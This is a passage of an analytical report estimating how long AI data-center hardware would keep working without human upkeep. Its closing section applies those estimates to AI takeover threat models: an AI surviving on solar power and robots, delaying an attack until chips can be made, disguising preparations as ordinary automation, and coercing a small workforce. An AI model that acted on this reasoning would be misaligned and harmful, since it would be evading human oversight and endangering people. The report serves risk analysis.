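At 1.2% a year, the highest ordinary SSD failure rate in the section on stranded chips, fewer than one of the 20 drives would have failed. Some of the drives worked again after the computer rebooted, so those failures were not permanent in the sense used here. Radiation is a plausible cause, since flash storage is sensitive to it, but Goh suspected the drives' controllers. HPE also ran an identical computer on Earth. According to DCD's *HPE plans second Spaceborne Computer will be linked Microsoft Azure*, the only difference HPE had reported by early 2021 was that more single bits flipped in space, and the system caught all of those flips. Fernandez's 2023 slides, *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing*, list the analysis of the failed drives as complete but don't give the cause.

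None of this stopped the computer, because it had spare drives and power supplies and its software reacted to problems early. The software stopped using a page of memory after too many correctable errors, slowed the servers when a reading went outside its normal range, and idled them when the station was short of power. An AI system could use all of these methods in an unattended data center if the hardware had enough built-in spare parts.

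HPE also had a problem that probably no one expected. Loose wires inside the computer floated in weightlessness until they touched the cooling fans, which slowly wore them down and filled the case with dust. HPE (2024) says that filters caught the dust and the team tied down the wires in the next version. A big AI site won't have floating wires, but the problem with Titan's resistors was similarly unexpected.

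The space station was also an attended site. It supplied power and cooling water, and HPE had written instructions for an astronaut to replace the failed power supply. People caused one of the interruptions in the first year, according to DCD's *HPE's Spaceborne Computer survives year ISS*. Other interruptions came from a failure of NASA's hardware, a network failure and planned maintenance.

Spaceborne Computer-2 followed in 2021, and HPE updated it with new drives in 2024. KIOXIA's *How SSDs Enable Experiments in Space on the ISS* reports no problems with any of the 16 drives by October 2025. KIOXIA makes the drives, so it has an interest in saying this. But if they had been as unreliable as the first computer's drives, the chance of no failures in a year and a half would have been less than one in a thousand. Choosing better drives apparently made a big difference, and a data center's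 owner can do that only before the people leave.

### Data-center GPUs in orbit

The American company Starcloud launched the first H100 into orbit in November 2025, on a satellite called Starcloud-1. A month later, Starcloud used the satellite to run a version of Google's Gemini and train a small language model. The satellite uses about 1 kilowatt and carries five Nvidia GPUs, according to McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*. One GPU, an A6000, failed during launch (The Next Web's *Starcloud raises $170M at a $1.1B valuation*).

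In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, said that the H100 had not yet had a fault that required a restart. This is weak evidence of how long GPUs last. Even at the high failure rate of 9% a year, a GPU has a 91% chance of surviving its first year. This GPU is also under less strain because it can't run continuously. The satellite's electronics sit in a material that absorbs heat by melting, and the computer has to stop before the material gets too hot.

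Johnston said that power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention. Those are also the two kinds of parts that failed on Spaceborne Computer-1. Evidence from two small machines in a high-radiation environment is weak, but it fits the earlier finding that a GPU may become useless because a cheaper part fails first.

Before launch, Starcloud tested chips in particle accelerators, where one day can deliver five years' worth of radiation, but this doesn't age the solder or coolant by five years. The company plans to run its later satellites for about five years without repairs, with extra solar panels and backups for critical parts, and to send work to another satellite when one fails. Its engineers think this is possible but haven't done it yet, and Starcloud is using the plan to raise money from investors.

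The next satellite should be a better test because it will have a large radiator to get rid of the heat. Starcloud first planned to launch it in October 2026, but *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the launch year as 2027.

### Lights-out data centers and the pandemic

A *lights-out* data center has no permanent staff on site. Telephone companies have run small equipment buildings this way for decades, and many small data centers near cities work the same way. The operator watches the site remotely and sends technicians to repair what breaks, test batteries, service generators and change filters. How often they come depends on the site, and operators rarely publish visit logs.

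Even rare repair visits can greatly extend how long a data center keeps running. Without repairs, the five-chiller hall in the section on cooling would run short of cooling after an average of 3.8 years. If a technician came every three months and fixed whatever had broken, a broken chiller would wait about six weeks on average, and the formula in that section gives an average time of more than 30 years. So a lights-out site that has run well for ten years is good evidence that a building doesn't need people every day, but not that it could do without them entirely.

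The Covid-19 pandemic provides only limited evidence, because nobody tried running data centers without any maintenance. In 2020, many operators reduced the number of people on site by splitting staff into separate shifts and keeping out visitors, and they put off upgrades and routine maintenance that could wait. But technicians still came to work and replaced failed parts, and many governments classed them as essential workers. The internet kept working under unusually heavy use, which suggests that data centers can put off some maintenance for a few months.

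The pandemic also interrupted HPE's examination of Spaceborne Computer-1. Fernandez told DCD that the suppliers who were supposed to examine its chips, memory and power supplies had closed or cut back to essential work. An unattended site whose drives were failing for an unknown reason would also have no suppliers to examine them, and in a total absence of people those suppliers would not reopen.

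### How far these cases are from a large AI site

| Case | What was missing | What people still supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natick | Repairs, new parts, ordinary air, accidental bumps | Grid power, remote control, servers tested beforehand |
| Spaceborne Computer-1 | Data center technicians, most repairs | Power, cooling, astronauts, remote control |
| Starcloud-1 | Repairs, new parts, air | Remote control, chips tested beforehand |
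| Lights-out sites | Permanent staff | Visits, new parts, power, remote control |
| Data centers in 2020 | Some staff, maintenance that could wait | Repairs, new parts, power, remote control |

Of the five, only Starcloud-1 makes its own electricity without people running a power station, and it uses about as much power as a toaster.

Natick is the closest to the powered but unattended case, but the whole tube used less power than two of Fairwater's racks. Each Natick rack drew 20 kilowatts, a seventh of what a Fairwater rack draws. Cold seawater surrounded the tube, so it needed no chillers or cooling towers. The test therefore mostly lacked the parts of an AI site that seemed most likely to fail first, such as chillers and neglected coolant in narrow channels.

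Natick's cooling system ran for the full 25 months. If such systems failed at a constant rate and lasted nine months on average, one would have only a 6% chance of running that long. If they lasted three years on average, the chance would be 50%. This is a reason to doubt very short estimates for simple cooling systems, but one success isn't enough to tell whether the average is three years or ten.

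All of these tests were also short. In their first two years, Titan's GPUs failed about as rarely as Natick's servers did. If the Natick servers had a defect that, like Titan's, took years to cause failures, Microsoft would probably have pulled them up before the failures began.

### What to change in the estimate

The Natick results are a reason to lower the estimates for shared parts, whose failures were assumed to disable 1%, 3% or 10% of servers per year. The land group's rate of 2.8% is close to the central estimate of 3%, although it covers every kind of server failure. How far to lower the estimates depends on how much of the improvement underwater would also occur in an empty building on land.

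If the nitrogen and the absence of people each reduced the failure rate by the same factor, that factor would be about 2.9, since 2.9 × 2.9 is about 8.4. The absence of people alone would then cut the central estimate from 3% to about 1%. That is probably too optimistic for AI servers, which carry much larger currents than Natick's, so a central estimate of 2% is a reasonable compromise. A low estimate of 0.5% is still above the rate Microsoft measured on the seabed. The high estimate should stay at 10%, because a poor batch of drives can fail at a high rate, as one did on Spaceborne Computer-1.

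The table shows the effect on the share of GPUs that would be usable after five years with no swapping, again assuming that power and cooling work and nothing has begun to wear out.

| Case | GPU failures per year | Servers disabled per year, before and after | Usable after 5 years, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.5% | 1%, now 0.5% | 93%, now 95% |
| Central | 2% | 3%, now 2% | 78%, now 82% |
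| High | 9% | 10%, no change | 39%, no change |

The change is small because Natick had no GPUs, and the few GPUs in orbit have not run long enough to justify changing the GPU failure rates. The typical lives of 7, 12 and 20 years also stay the same, since none of these tests lasted long enough to show wear-out.

The cooling estimates don't change either, but the overall estimate should allow for some chance of an unforeseen failure. Natick and Spaceborne Computer-1 both ran until people chose to switch them off. If each had a 50% chance of avoiding a fault that stopped the whole system, both would still have avoided one 25% of the time. So two successes don't rule out a fairly high risk that an unforeseen failure would shut down an unattended site within two years.

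## Combining the parts into one estimate

Consider a site with 100,000 accelerators that are past their early failures but otherwise new, where electricity keeps arriving and nobody enters the building. With the central inputs below, about 96,000 accelerators would be usable after a year. None would be usable after 18 months, because the cooling would have stopped. Several of the inputs are guesses, so all the results in this section are illustrations rather than forecasts for any real site.

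### The model

The usable share of the original capacity after t years is

C(t) = S(t) × N(t) × W(t)

S is the share of accelerators that survive, and N is the share of survivors that are not stranded by a failed server part. W is 1 while power, cooling and software all work. If any of them stops, the whole system stops and W becomes 0. NIST calls this a series model.

Write r for the annual failure rate of the accelerators, L for their typical wear-out life and q for the rate at which shared parts disable servers. Then

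S(t) = exp(−rt − (t/L)^5)

N(t) = exp(−qt)

Polluted air multiplies both r and q. If someone swaps parts and recovers a share s of the stranded accelerators, N becomes N + s(1 − N).

| Input | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators failing per year (r) | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Typical wear-out life (L) | 7 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| Servers disabled by shared parts per year (q) | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
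| Multiplier for contamination | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Power lasts, total absence | 4 hours | 3 days | 10 days |
| Cooling lasts, powered but unattended | 1 month | 18 months | 4 years |
| Cooling lasts, tended without new parts | 3 years | 12 years | 20 years |
| Stranded accelerators recovered, tended | Half | 80% | All |
| Chance that a software lapse stops the site within five years | 30% | 10% | 2% |
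| Unforeseen faults that stop a site, per hundred sites per year | 30 | 10 | 2 |

The site has diesel generators and closed cooling loops with chillers. Three rows contain new judgments. For tended cooling, if technicians had no parts to fix broken chillers, and large chillers failed at the Army's rate of 4.6% a year, 63% would still work after ten years, compared with 55% of the accelerators. Cooling capacity would therefore fall roughly as fast as the load, and the site might run out of filters, seals and coolant chemicals before it ran short of working chillers.

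The recovery shares and the last row are guesses. Natick and Spaceborne Computer-1 ran for a combined 3.8 years without a fault that stopped the whole system. The chance of that is 68% at the central rate and 32% at the pessimistic rate, so the two tests provide little evidence for one rate over the other.

The model is too simple in two ways. Its cooling times mark when a building can no longer cool half its load, so a real site would lose some capacity before that date and keep some after it. The model also assumes that the site runs without interruption until the end. A data center financier told Malik that some AI sites are up only about 80% of the time, even with staff.

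### The central case in full

In the powered but unattended case, the arithmetic for the first year is:

1. Failures at a constant 2% leave 100,000 × exp(−0.02), or 98,020 accelerators.
2. Wear-out multiplies this by exp(−(1/12)^5), which is 0.999996. It removes less than one accelerator.
3. Shared parts leave exp(−0.02), or 98.02%, of the survivors usable, which is 96,079.
4. Power, cooling and software still work, so W is 1 and the usable capacity is 96%.

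After five years, the first two steps give 100,000 × exp(−0.1 − 0.0126) = 89,354 survivors. Failures of shared parts leave 90.5% of those working, or 80,851. But the cooling stopped after 18 months, so W is 0 and the usable capacity is zero.

The table gives the results for all three cases. It leaves out the last two rows of inputs, which are chances rather than dates.

| Case and inputs | What stops it first | 1 week | 1 month | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
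| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total absence, pessimistic | Power, 4 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total absence, central | Power, 3 days | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total absence, optimistic | Power, 10 days | Over 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unattended, pessimistic | Cooling, 1 month | 99% | 98%, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unattended, central | Cooling, 18 months | Over 99% | Over 99% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
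| Unattended, optimistic | Cooling, 4 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Tended, pessimistic | Cooling, 3 years | Over 99% | 98% | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Tended, central | Cooling, 12 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% | 88% | 53% |
| Tended, optimistic | Cooling, 20 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 97% | 92% |

In the unattended case, there is about a 17% chance with the central inputs, and about 9% with the optimistic ones, that a software lapse or an unforeseen fault stops the site before a cooling failure does.

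These figures are for inference that can use any number of accelerators. The same hardware would get less done in training. *ReviveMoE* mentions that Meta spent 56% of the training time for its OPT-175B model dealing with failures, even though it had technicians.

### Why the chips rarely set the end date

In the central unattended case, about 97,000 of the 100,000 accelerators still work on the day the cooling stops. For the site to have lost half of its usable capacity by then, accelerators would have to fail at 44% a year, nearly twice Titan's worst rate. Halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% wouldn't keep the site running a day longer.

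Outages at staffed sites also tend to start outside the GPUs. Delta had eight system-wide outages in 855 days, according to Cui and colleagues, and GPU errors caused none of them. Networks caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. People restored the system each time. In an empty building, any outage that software couldn't fix would have been permanent.

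The hardware can remain usable after capacity falls to zero, because most wear stops when the power is off. If somebody restored the cooling after five years, most of the 97,000 should start again, provided the air had stayed dry.

AI Impacts cites a GPU lifetime of five to seven years. This is probably too short for the chips themselves, since with the central inputs 89% would still be able to work at age five and 81% at age seven. But it is too long for an unattended site, and far too long for a site in total human absence.

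### Which inputs matter most

The table below compares inputs by total work, because capacity at year five in the unattended case is zero for almost any choice of inputs. Work is measured in years of full-capacity computing during the first ten years, so 1.0 equals 100,000 accelerators running at full speed for one year. Each row changes one input and keeps the others at their central values. The last column assumes that someone keeps the cooling running for all ten years but replaces parts only in the last row.

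| Input changed | Range | Cooling lasts 18 months | Cooling lasts 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 1.46 | 7.8 |
| How long unrepaired cooling lasts | 1 month to 4 years | 0.08 to 3.7 | |
| Onset of wear-out | 7 to 20 years | 1.46 | 5.6 to 8.2 |
| Permanent loss rate | 9% to 0.5% | 1.38 to 1.47 | 5.8 to 8.4 |
| Derating | 500-watt cap | 1.21 | 6.6 to 6.8 |
| Cannibalization | All stranded accelerators recovered | 1.48 | 8.6 |

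Repairing the cooling has by far the largest effect, increasing total work more than fivefold. With the cooling repaired, the time when wear-out begins has the next largest effect, closely followed by the permanent loss rate, then derating and cannibalization. Without the repair, wear-out makes no visible difference because the site stops long before wear-out begins.

Derating reduces the total in both columns. The cap slows the accelerators by 17%, and the extra service life doesn't make up for that within ten years. Derating could still raise the total in the unattended case if the lower heat load kept the cooling adequate for about 22 months instead of 18.

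Cannibalization matters more if the software needs complete servers.

Better software could affect the estimate more than any of the chip inputs. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by analysts at Alpine Macro that software can make Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as it originally was. Doubling the speed would more than make up for the accelerators lost in ten years in the central case for a tended site. Programmers have already made some of those improvements, though, so a site that starts with well-tuned software would gain less.

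### From one site to a hundred

Sites would stop at different times. Suppose there are 100 sites with 100,000 accelerators each, powered but unattended. In this made-up mix, 30 use cooling towers, 50 use chillers with closed loops, and 20 use dry coolers in cool climates. The central estimates of how long their cooling would last are 9 months, 18 months and 3 years, respectively. Suppose also that half the sites of each type lose cooling within that time, half of the rest lose it in the next period of the same length, and so on.

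| | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower sites with cooling | 12 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Closed-loop sites with cooling | 31 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Dry-cooler sites with cooling | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Sites also spared by software lapses and unforeseen faults | 53 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Usable accelerators | 5 million | 510,000 | 33,000 |

These are averages, so 0.7 sites typically means one site or none. If the sites failed independently, the chance that at least one was running after ten years would be about 52%.

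After five years, a typical site has no working accelerators, but the group as a whole still has half a million, or 5% of the original 10 million. The long-run estimate therefore depends on the unusual sites that last longer, which would be missed by applying the average site's lifetime to every site. Dry-cooler sites make up a fifth of the group at the start but four-fifths of the sites that still have cooling after ten years.

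The ten-year figure is fragile for the same reason. The cooling section's high estimate for dry coolers was seven years, but under the halving rule some last longer. If none did, no accelerators would be running at year ten. Pollution, a hot summer or a shared software defect could also shut down the last few sites at the same time.

In total absence, only sites with their own renewable power would keep running. Suppose one accelerator in a thousand is at a site with solar panels, batteries and dry coolers, though that share may be too high. With the central inputs, and with half of the solar supply failing each year, about 3,400 of the original 10 million accelerators would be usable after one year and about 40 after five.

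### Interruptions counted as dead chips

Published estimates of GPU lifetimes often contain errors that a reader can check. One is treating the interruption rate in a training log as a failure rate. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* does this with the GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, and gets a failure rate of about 9% a year. It then multiplies that rate by three to get about 27% over three years, whereas the survival formula gives about 24%.

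The result also contradicts the article's headline claim that GPUs last one to three years, since most would last longer. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim and adds that even GPUs used less heavily last five years at most. But on Titan, more than 90% of the GPUs in the best positions were still working after six years.

A rate that is right for one purpose can also be wrong for another. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* assumes that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours, or about six years, so a cluster of 100,000 has a failure every half hour. This equals 17.5 failures per hundred GPUs per year, almost exactly the rate of interruptions from all causes in the Llama 3 run. The figure is sensible for planning how often to save a training job, but if it were used as the rate at which GPUs fail permanently, 58% would be gone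 after five years, compared with about 10% at the central rate.

Repair tickets cause the same confusion. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46% of the tickets were for software faults, 41% for hardware, and 13% for problems with the building or its environment, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026). Even a hardware ticket doesn't necessarily end with a new GPU.

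### Depreciation taken for service life

A lifetime taken from a company's accounts, or from an argument about profits, probably isn't a physical one. Companies can lengthen the depreciation period for servers they already own without making those servers more durable. Amazon used a three-year period for its servers in 2019 and a six-year period in 2024, according to theCUBE Research. Alphabet and Microsoft went from four years to six in 2023.

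The claim that AI hardware is worthless after three years is also about money. Fortune (2026) notes that the old chips can physically run much longer. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a working H100 loses nearly all its value once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output.

### Constant rates extended for decades

If accelerators failed at a constant 2% a year, half would still work after 35 years. Adding the central wear-out assumption shortens that half-life to a little over ten years. An estimated half-life several times longer than anyone has run the equipment probably leaves out wear-out.

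Hard drive failures are much better documented than accelerator failures, but even hard drives' long-term survival is uncertain. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) uses data on 504,624 drives belonging to the storage company Backblaze to forecast the survival of eight drive models under four sets of assumptions about aging and future trends. The four forecasts for each model differed by at most 3.9 percentage points at five years, but by 15 to 27 points at fifteen years. Only 2% of the recorded running time came from drives more than eight years old.

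Extending a trend can mislead as much as extending a rate. When Amer and Long projected a past improvement in the fleet forward indefinitely, the result implied that a typical new drive had about a two-in-three chance of never failing. A textbook bathtub curve isn't a safe substitute either, since the one they tested predicted 2.4 times as many failures as occurred.

A constant failure rate can also be too pessimistic, because bad units fail early and the remaining ones are more reliable. Meta cut the failure rate of its large jobs from 14% to 4% by finding and removing servers that failed repeatedly, which Kokolis and colleagues call "lemon nodes". Suppose 5% of accelerators fail at 20% a year and the rest at about 1%, so the average starts at 2%. Without wear-out, 86% would survive ten years, compared with 82% if every accelerator failed at 2% a year.

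### Independent failures assumed where one part serves all

If each of five chillers had an independent 1% chance of not restarting after a voltage dip, all five would fail to restart once in ten billion dips. At Microsoft's site near Sydney, all five failed to restart. Microsoft's explanation, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, was that the pumps never got the run signal from the chillers, so one kind of control fault stopped them all. An extremely small probability, or an expected lifetime of thousands of years, usually means that somebody has treated failures that share a cause as independent and multiplied their probabilities. This mistake can be found by listing what all the units depend on, such as a pump, a controller, a fuel tank or a version of the firmware.

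Assuming that parts fail independently also makes the range around an estimate too narrow. Amer and Long forecast ranges that should have contained the number of drive failures in a year 95% of the time. The ranges did so only 44% of the time without an allowance for good and bad years that affect many drives together, and 92% of the time with one. An older study of Google's clusters that they cite, *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, found that a large share of machine outages came in bursts, so models that assumed independent failures overstated how much of the storage would be available.

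## What hardware decay means for arguments about AI takeover

If an AI system killed everyone today, nearly all of its computers would lose power within about ten days. This supports the argument that such an attack would be suicidal. It doesn't settle whether an AI with solar panels and a few robots could survive, and it matters much less for a takeover in which people stay alive and keep working.

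### The argument that killing everyone would be suicidal

AI Impacts was responding to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. The essay's reply is that both sides can lose a conflict. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. AI systems need electricity from a grid that people run.
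2. Parts of that system keep breaking, and people make and install the replacements.
3. GPUs last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes a supply chain spread across the world, with only a few companies at each step and much of the know-how in engineers' heads.
4. An AI that killed everyone would therefore destroy what keeps it running, unless it could already do all this work itself.
5. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them.
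6. So an AI with long-term goals has a strong reason not to kill everyone until it can replace them.

AI Impacts considers several objections. The AI might figure out the supply chain on its own, but without testing every step it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find these skills hard to learn. The AI could test the skills first, but people would notice it making chips or running its own grid much more easily than lying about its goals. It could also enslave or persuade the people who have the skills, but there are many of them in many countries.

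One reader commented that the essay overstates the difficulties because it doesn't look for ways the AI could solve them. The reader accepts that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

In an online debate in 2025, one participant argued that an AI would need very little to survive without humans. In this scenario, everyone dies except an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, which runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. Each chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI. The robots build more robots from scrap and repair each other. Because the AI can't make new chips yet, it keeps the old ones clean and far below their rated temperature. The participant thought solar cells would work for 30 years and GPUs for decades, leaving plenty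 of time to learn chipmaking.

The AI might also get by with a simpler chip industry than ours. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with much simpler machines, but too slowly to be profitable. An AI with no competitors could accept slower production and fill huge warehouses with these machines.

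The other participant, who assumed the AI would depend on the grid, replied that the grid would collapse within days and leave the AI without electricity. After learning that the AI in the example had its own solar power, the same person agreed that it could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

The reply about the grid assumes total absence. The solar example assumes a small operation in a world without people, where robots tend the machines but have no new parts. AI Impacts uses both assumptions in one argument, total absence for the grid and robot maintenance without new parts for GPU lifetimes. Neither side assumes that the machines have power but are left unattended.

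### How the premises hold up

The premise about the grid is right for almost all of today's computing. A typical site would have grid power for about one day and diesel for perhaps two more.

The solar example is realistic at a small scale. At Fairwater, each GPU and its share of the rack use about 2 kilowatts. If solar panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, running one GPU day and night takes about 25 panels of 400 watts each. It also takes 28 kilowatt-hours of batteries to last a 14-hour night, about half the capacity of an electric car's battery. But one copy of a very large model may need a whole 72-GPU rack, which takes 1,750 panels and 2 megawatt-hours of batteries. A site with 100,000 GPUs would need 2.5 million panels. So solar power could keep a small number of AI copies running, but not most of the world's accelerators.

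The robots would also have to start repairs early, because half of the large inverters could be dead within 13 months.

The essay's five to seven years is probably too short for the chips, but "decades" is too long for chips that run all the time. In the central case, if robots tended 10 million new accelerators and ran them all continuously, about 350,000 would still work after 15 years and fewer than 20 after 20 years.

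An AI that needed only a small part of this stock could switch the rest off. If it divided the 10 million accelerators into ten batches and ran each for ten years, it would have at least half a million working at any time for a century. This assumes that chips don't age in dry storage, and nobody has tested whether an accelerator would start after 50 years on a shelf.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the AI could make its first new chips before the old ones ran out. If that took ten years, the existing stock would be more than enough. The skeptic in the 2025 debate thought an AI that hadn't automated the economy first would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. If that is right, the stock would probably run out first, even with careful storage. Neither number comes from a detailed study of how to rebuild a chip industry, and data on how chips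 age can't substitute for such a study.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a *self-sufficient* AI population as a milestone that doesn't depend on how long old chips last. Such a population is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might get more copies by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources.

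This goes beyond all three cases in this report, because the robots must make new parts as well as do the upkeep. It also depends on both how capable the AI is and what people have let it do. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power stations, but people still run them. If everyone died, the AI might struggle to build enough robots to save the grid. It would have only days to do so, by the estimates in the section on electricity.

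Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, they attribute the difference mainly to their views on robots, repairs and unwritten knowledge.

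**Robots.** Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. Cotra thinks these are limited mostly by their software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough, especially the hands, which lack the touch and precision of human hands. He expects that even after a good prototype exists, producing 100 million to a billion cheap, reliable robots will take 10 to 20 years.

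If factories made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled output every year, the total would pass 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. That could roughly fit either forecast, depending on how many robots an AI needs and whether today's models count as the start of the trend.

Lee worries about a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate but still hadn't done so. He suspects reliability and the cost of human upkeep are part of the reason.

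Repairs would be an even bigger problem for an AI relying on salvaged parts. Suppose each robot has 30 interchangeable motors (a made-up number) and burns out one a week. If robots can swap motors but can't make or fix them, the number of working robots halves about every five months. The AI would then run out of robots long before it ran out of GPUs. Motors are much easier to rebuild than chips, though, so rebuilding them would be an early test of whether the AI could manufacture anything.

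**Unwritten knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that aren't written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. AI Impacts makes a similar point. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before any takeover, because automating chip production is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest from textbooks and trial and error.

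If Lee's "decades" also applied to an AI, accelerators running continuously would probably wear out sooner. The solar example therefore requires storage and careful rationing.

### Keeping a small human workforce

An AI could also keep some people to do the work that robots can't. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than full self-sufficiency, in which a thousand unskilled workers sustain an AI population by wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee thinks something like this would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest, and that person has to be on site, for example at a mine in Chile.

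Cotra then suggested that millions of robots might do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee didn't find this plausible either. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to track the number as it falls. Once it drops to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need only a small group of people, coerced or willing.

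According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible intermediate step in which an AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Meanwhile, car factories could switch to making robots, as factories switched to making weapons in past wars.

If chips decay slowly, the AI could do without mines and chip factories for a while, so it would need fewer people. At 300 workers per site, the number planned for Abilene, a hundred large sites would need about 30,000 people, plus the workers who supply their electricity. With good upkeep but no new parts, the sites would keep about 88% of their capacity for five years in the central case. Keeping AI running for five years could therefore take far fewer people than keeping it running forever, and the smaller number matters more for a takeover attempt in the near future.

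### Delay, deterrence and the order of events

An AI that plans ahead would know all this, as readers pointed out in reply to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the copy of the AI Impacts essay on the forum LessWrong ("TAI" means transformative AI). One wrote that an AI able to kill everybody in an instant would presumably have secured its independence already. Another expected that a greedy AI's most efficient route would include keeping some people around, possibly for generations.

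This is a good objection to treating decay as a permanent safeguard. AI Impacts mostly shows that it would be a mistake for an AI to kill everyone before automating its upkeep. The AI could still automate its upkeep and then attack, or take control and keep the workers. Decay would prevent the attack only if automation never became good enough, or if people noticed the preparations and stopped them.

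Hardware decay could still make an AI delay a takeover attempt for a long time, but not necessarily until it is fully self-sufficient. Suppose robots can already maintain the power and cooling, but the AI needs another eight years to learn to make chips. In the central case with upkeep, about 72% of its accelerators would still be usable when the first new ones arrived. The AI could therefore attack eight years before it met Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, if it accepted the risk that chipmaking would take longer than expected. A cautious AI would wait, because if chipmaking took 15 years, almost none of its accelerators would still be usable.

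The preparations might also be less conspicuous than AI Impacts expects. An AI secretly running a chip factory would look alarming, but robots that repair cooling pumps and replace servers would look like ordinary automation. Companies have commercial reasons to buy them, and Meta is already testing some in its data centers. A reader comment on Understanding AI quotes the view that few if any robots have the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. If so, a remaining dependence on people may be easier to find in power line repair than in server replacement, since nobody in the cases above has robots repairing power lines.

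### An AI that doesn't care whether it survives

The argument from decay applies only to an AI with long-term goals. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that an AI without such goals would also have less reason to seek power and kill everyone. That reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it. Some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could be given a destructive goal or make a mistake. One LessWrong reply describes an AI agent that plays the part of a villain without thinking ahead. It does enormous damage and only later finds that it needs maintenance, when the people who could provide it are gone.

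Hardware decay wouldn't deter an AI like that, but it could stop the AI from finishing. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, studied with two colleagues whether an AI could cause human extinction. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he lists four things the AI would need, including the ability to keep operating without human support. People are so numerous and spread out that some would survive the first disaster. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of them would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to go after the survivors once society had started to collapse.

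By then most of the AI's computers would probably be off. If a collapse took months, power stations might keep some staff for longer, but the grid would become less reliable. So hardware decay would make it harder for a reckless AI to kill everyone, but would do almost nothing to prevent the initial deaths.

### Losing control while people keep the machines running

A takeover doesn't have to kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to regain it. People might remain alive and even prosperous in that case. Cotra thinks an AI could take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work.

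In that situation, technicians would still change the filters and chip factories would still deliver GPUs, so the decay rates estimated for an abandoned data center wouldn't apply. People would have some leverage, though, because they could refuse to work.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models how much that leverage is worth. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources. If people get too little to keep working, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could. This fraction ranges from 0, where the AI depends on people completely, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

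An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the share 1 − θ, because that is what their cooperation adds. Let x be the share people need to keep working and to be as well off as they were before AI. (If those two shares differ, x is the larger.) A bargain that leaves both sides better off is possible only if

θ < 1 − x

If people need 20% of the resources, for example, such a bargain is possible as long as the AI would lose more than 20% of its output without people. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because an AI with enough bargaining power may give people only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than before AI.

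In the model, θ is a single number, but hardware decay suggests that it depends on how long people refuse to work. The table uses the central estimates for how soon different refusals would hurt.

| What people stop doing | Effect on the AI's computing |
| --- | --- |
| Running the grid | Stops after 1 day, or 3 with diesel |
| Maintaining data centers | Stops after about 18 months |
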